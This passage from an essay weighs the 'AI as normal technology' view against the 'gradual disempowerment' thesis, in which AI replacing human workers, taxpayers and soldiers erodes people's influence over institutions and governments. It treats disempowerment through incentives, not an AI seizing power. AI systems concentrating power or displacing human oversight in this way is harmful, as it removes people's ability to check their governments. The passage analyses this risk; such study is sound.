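Users would still have to let the agents choose how to pay, and they could switch to a rival's agent if refused payments became a nuisance. A company would also need a very large share of the transactions that a particular convention governs, which is much harder to get than a large number of users. For example, a company that controlled nearly half of the cars might influence which side of the road people drive on, but an assistant that a billion people ask for recipes would not.

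### Normal technology or gradual disempowerment

How far people will hand such decisions to AI is disputed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI, like electricity and the internet, to change society greatly but over decades, because people and organisations take time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for an estimated 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to notice when they depend too heavily on one system and to find alternatives.

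The number of weekly users has grown much faster than this account might suggest, but the account is about how deeply people come to rely on the technology. The 1 per cent who use AI as their main source of news fit it well. Narayanan and Kapoor also take some risks of AI seriously, including greater concentration of power and the decline of the free press.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, writers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Firms and governments that refuse to replace people will tend to lose out to those that do, so a society could reach this point through many steps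 that each seem reasonable.

This argument is about incentives, and so far little direct measurement supports it. It also assumes that people won't use laws and elections to stop the process while they still have influence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have time to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that people's influence would be shrinking during that time, and that those who gained from AI could use their growing power to shape the laws.

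Gradual disempowerment would work by changing the payoffs, not by anyone changing what people expect of one another, so it would not refute the optimistic claim. But it would make the claim matter less, particularly for the convention of obedience. A government whose tax collectors, police and soldiers were mostly AI systems would depend much less on the cooperation that Hume and Sharp thought every ruler needed. Even if its subjects all learned that everyone else wanted to disobey, as the people of Leipzig did in 1989, their refusal might no longer stop the government from working.
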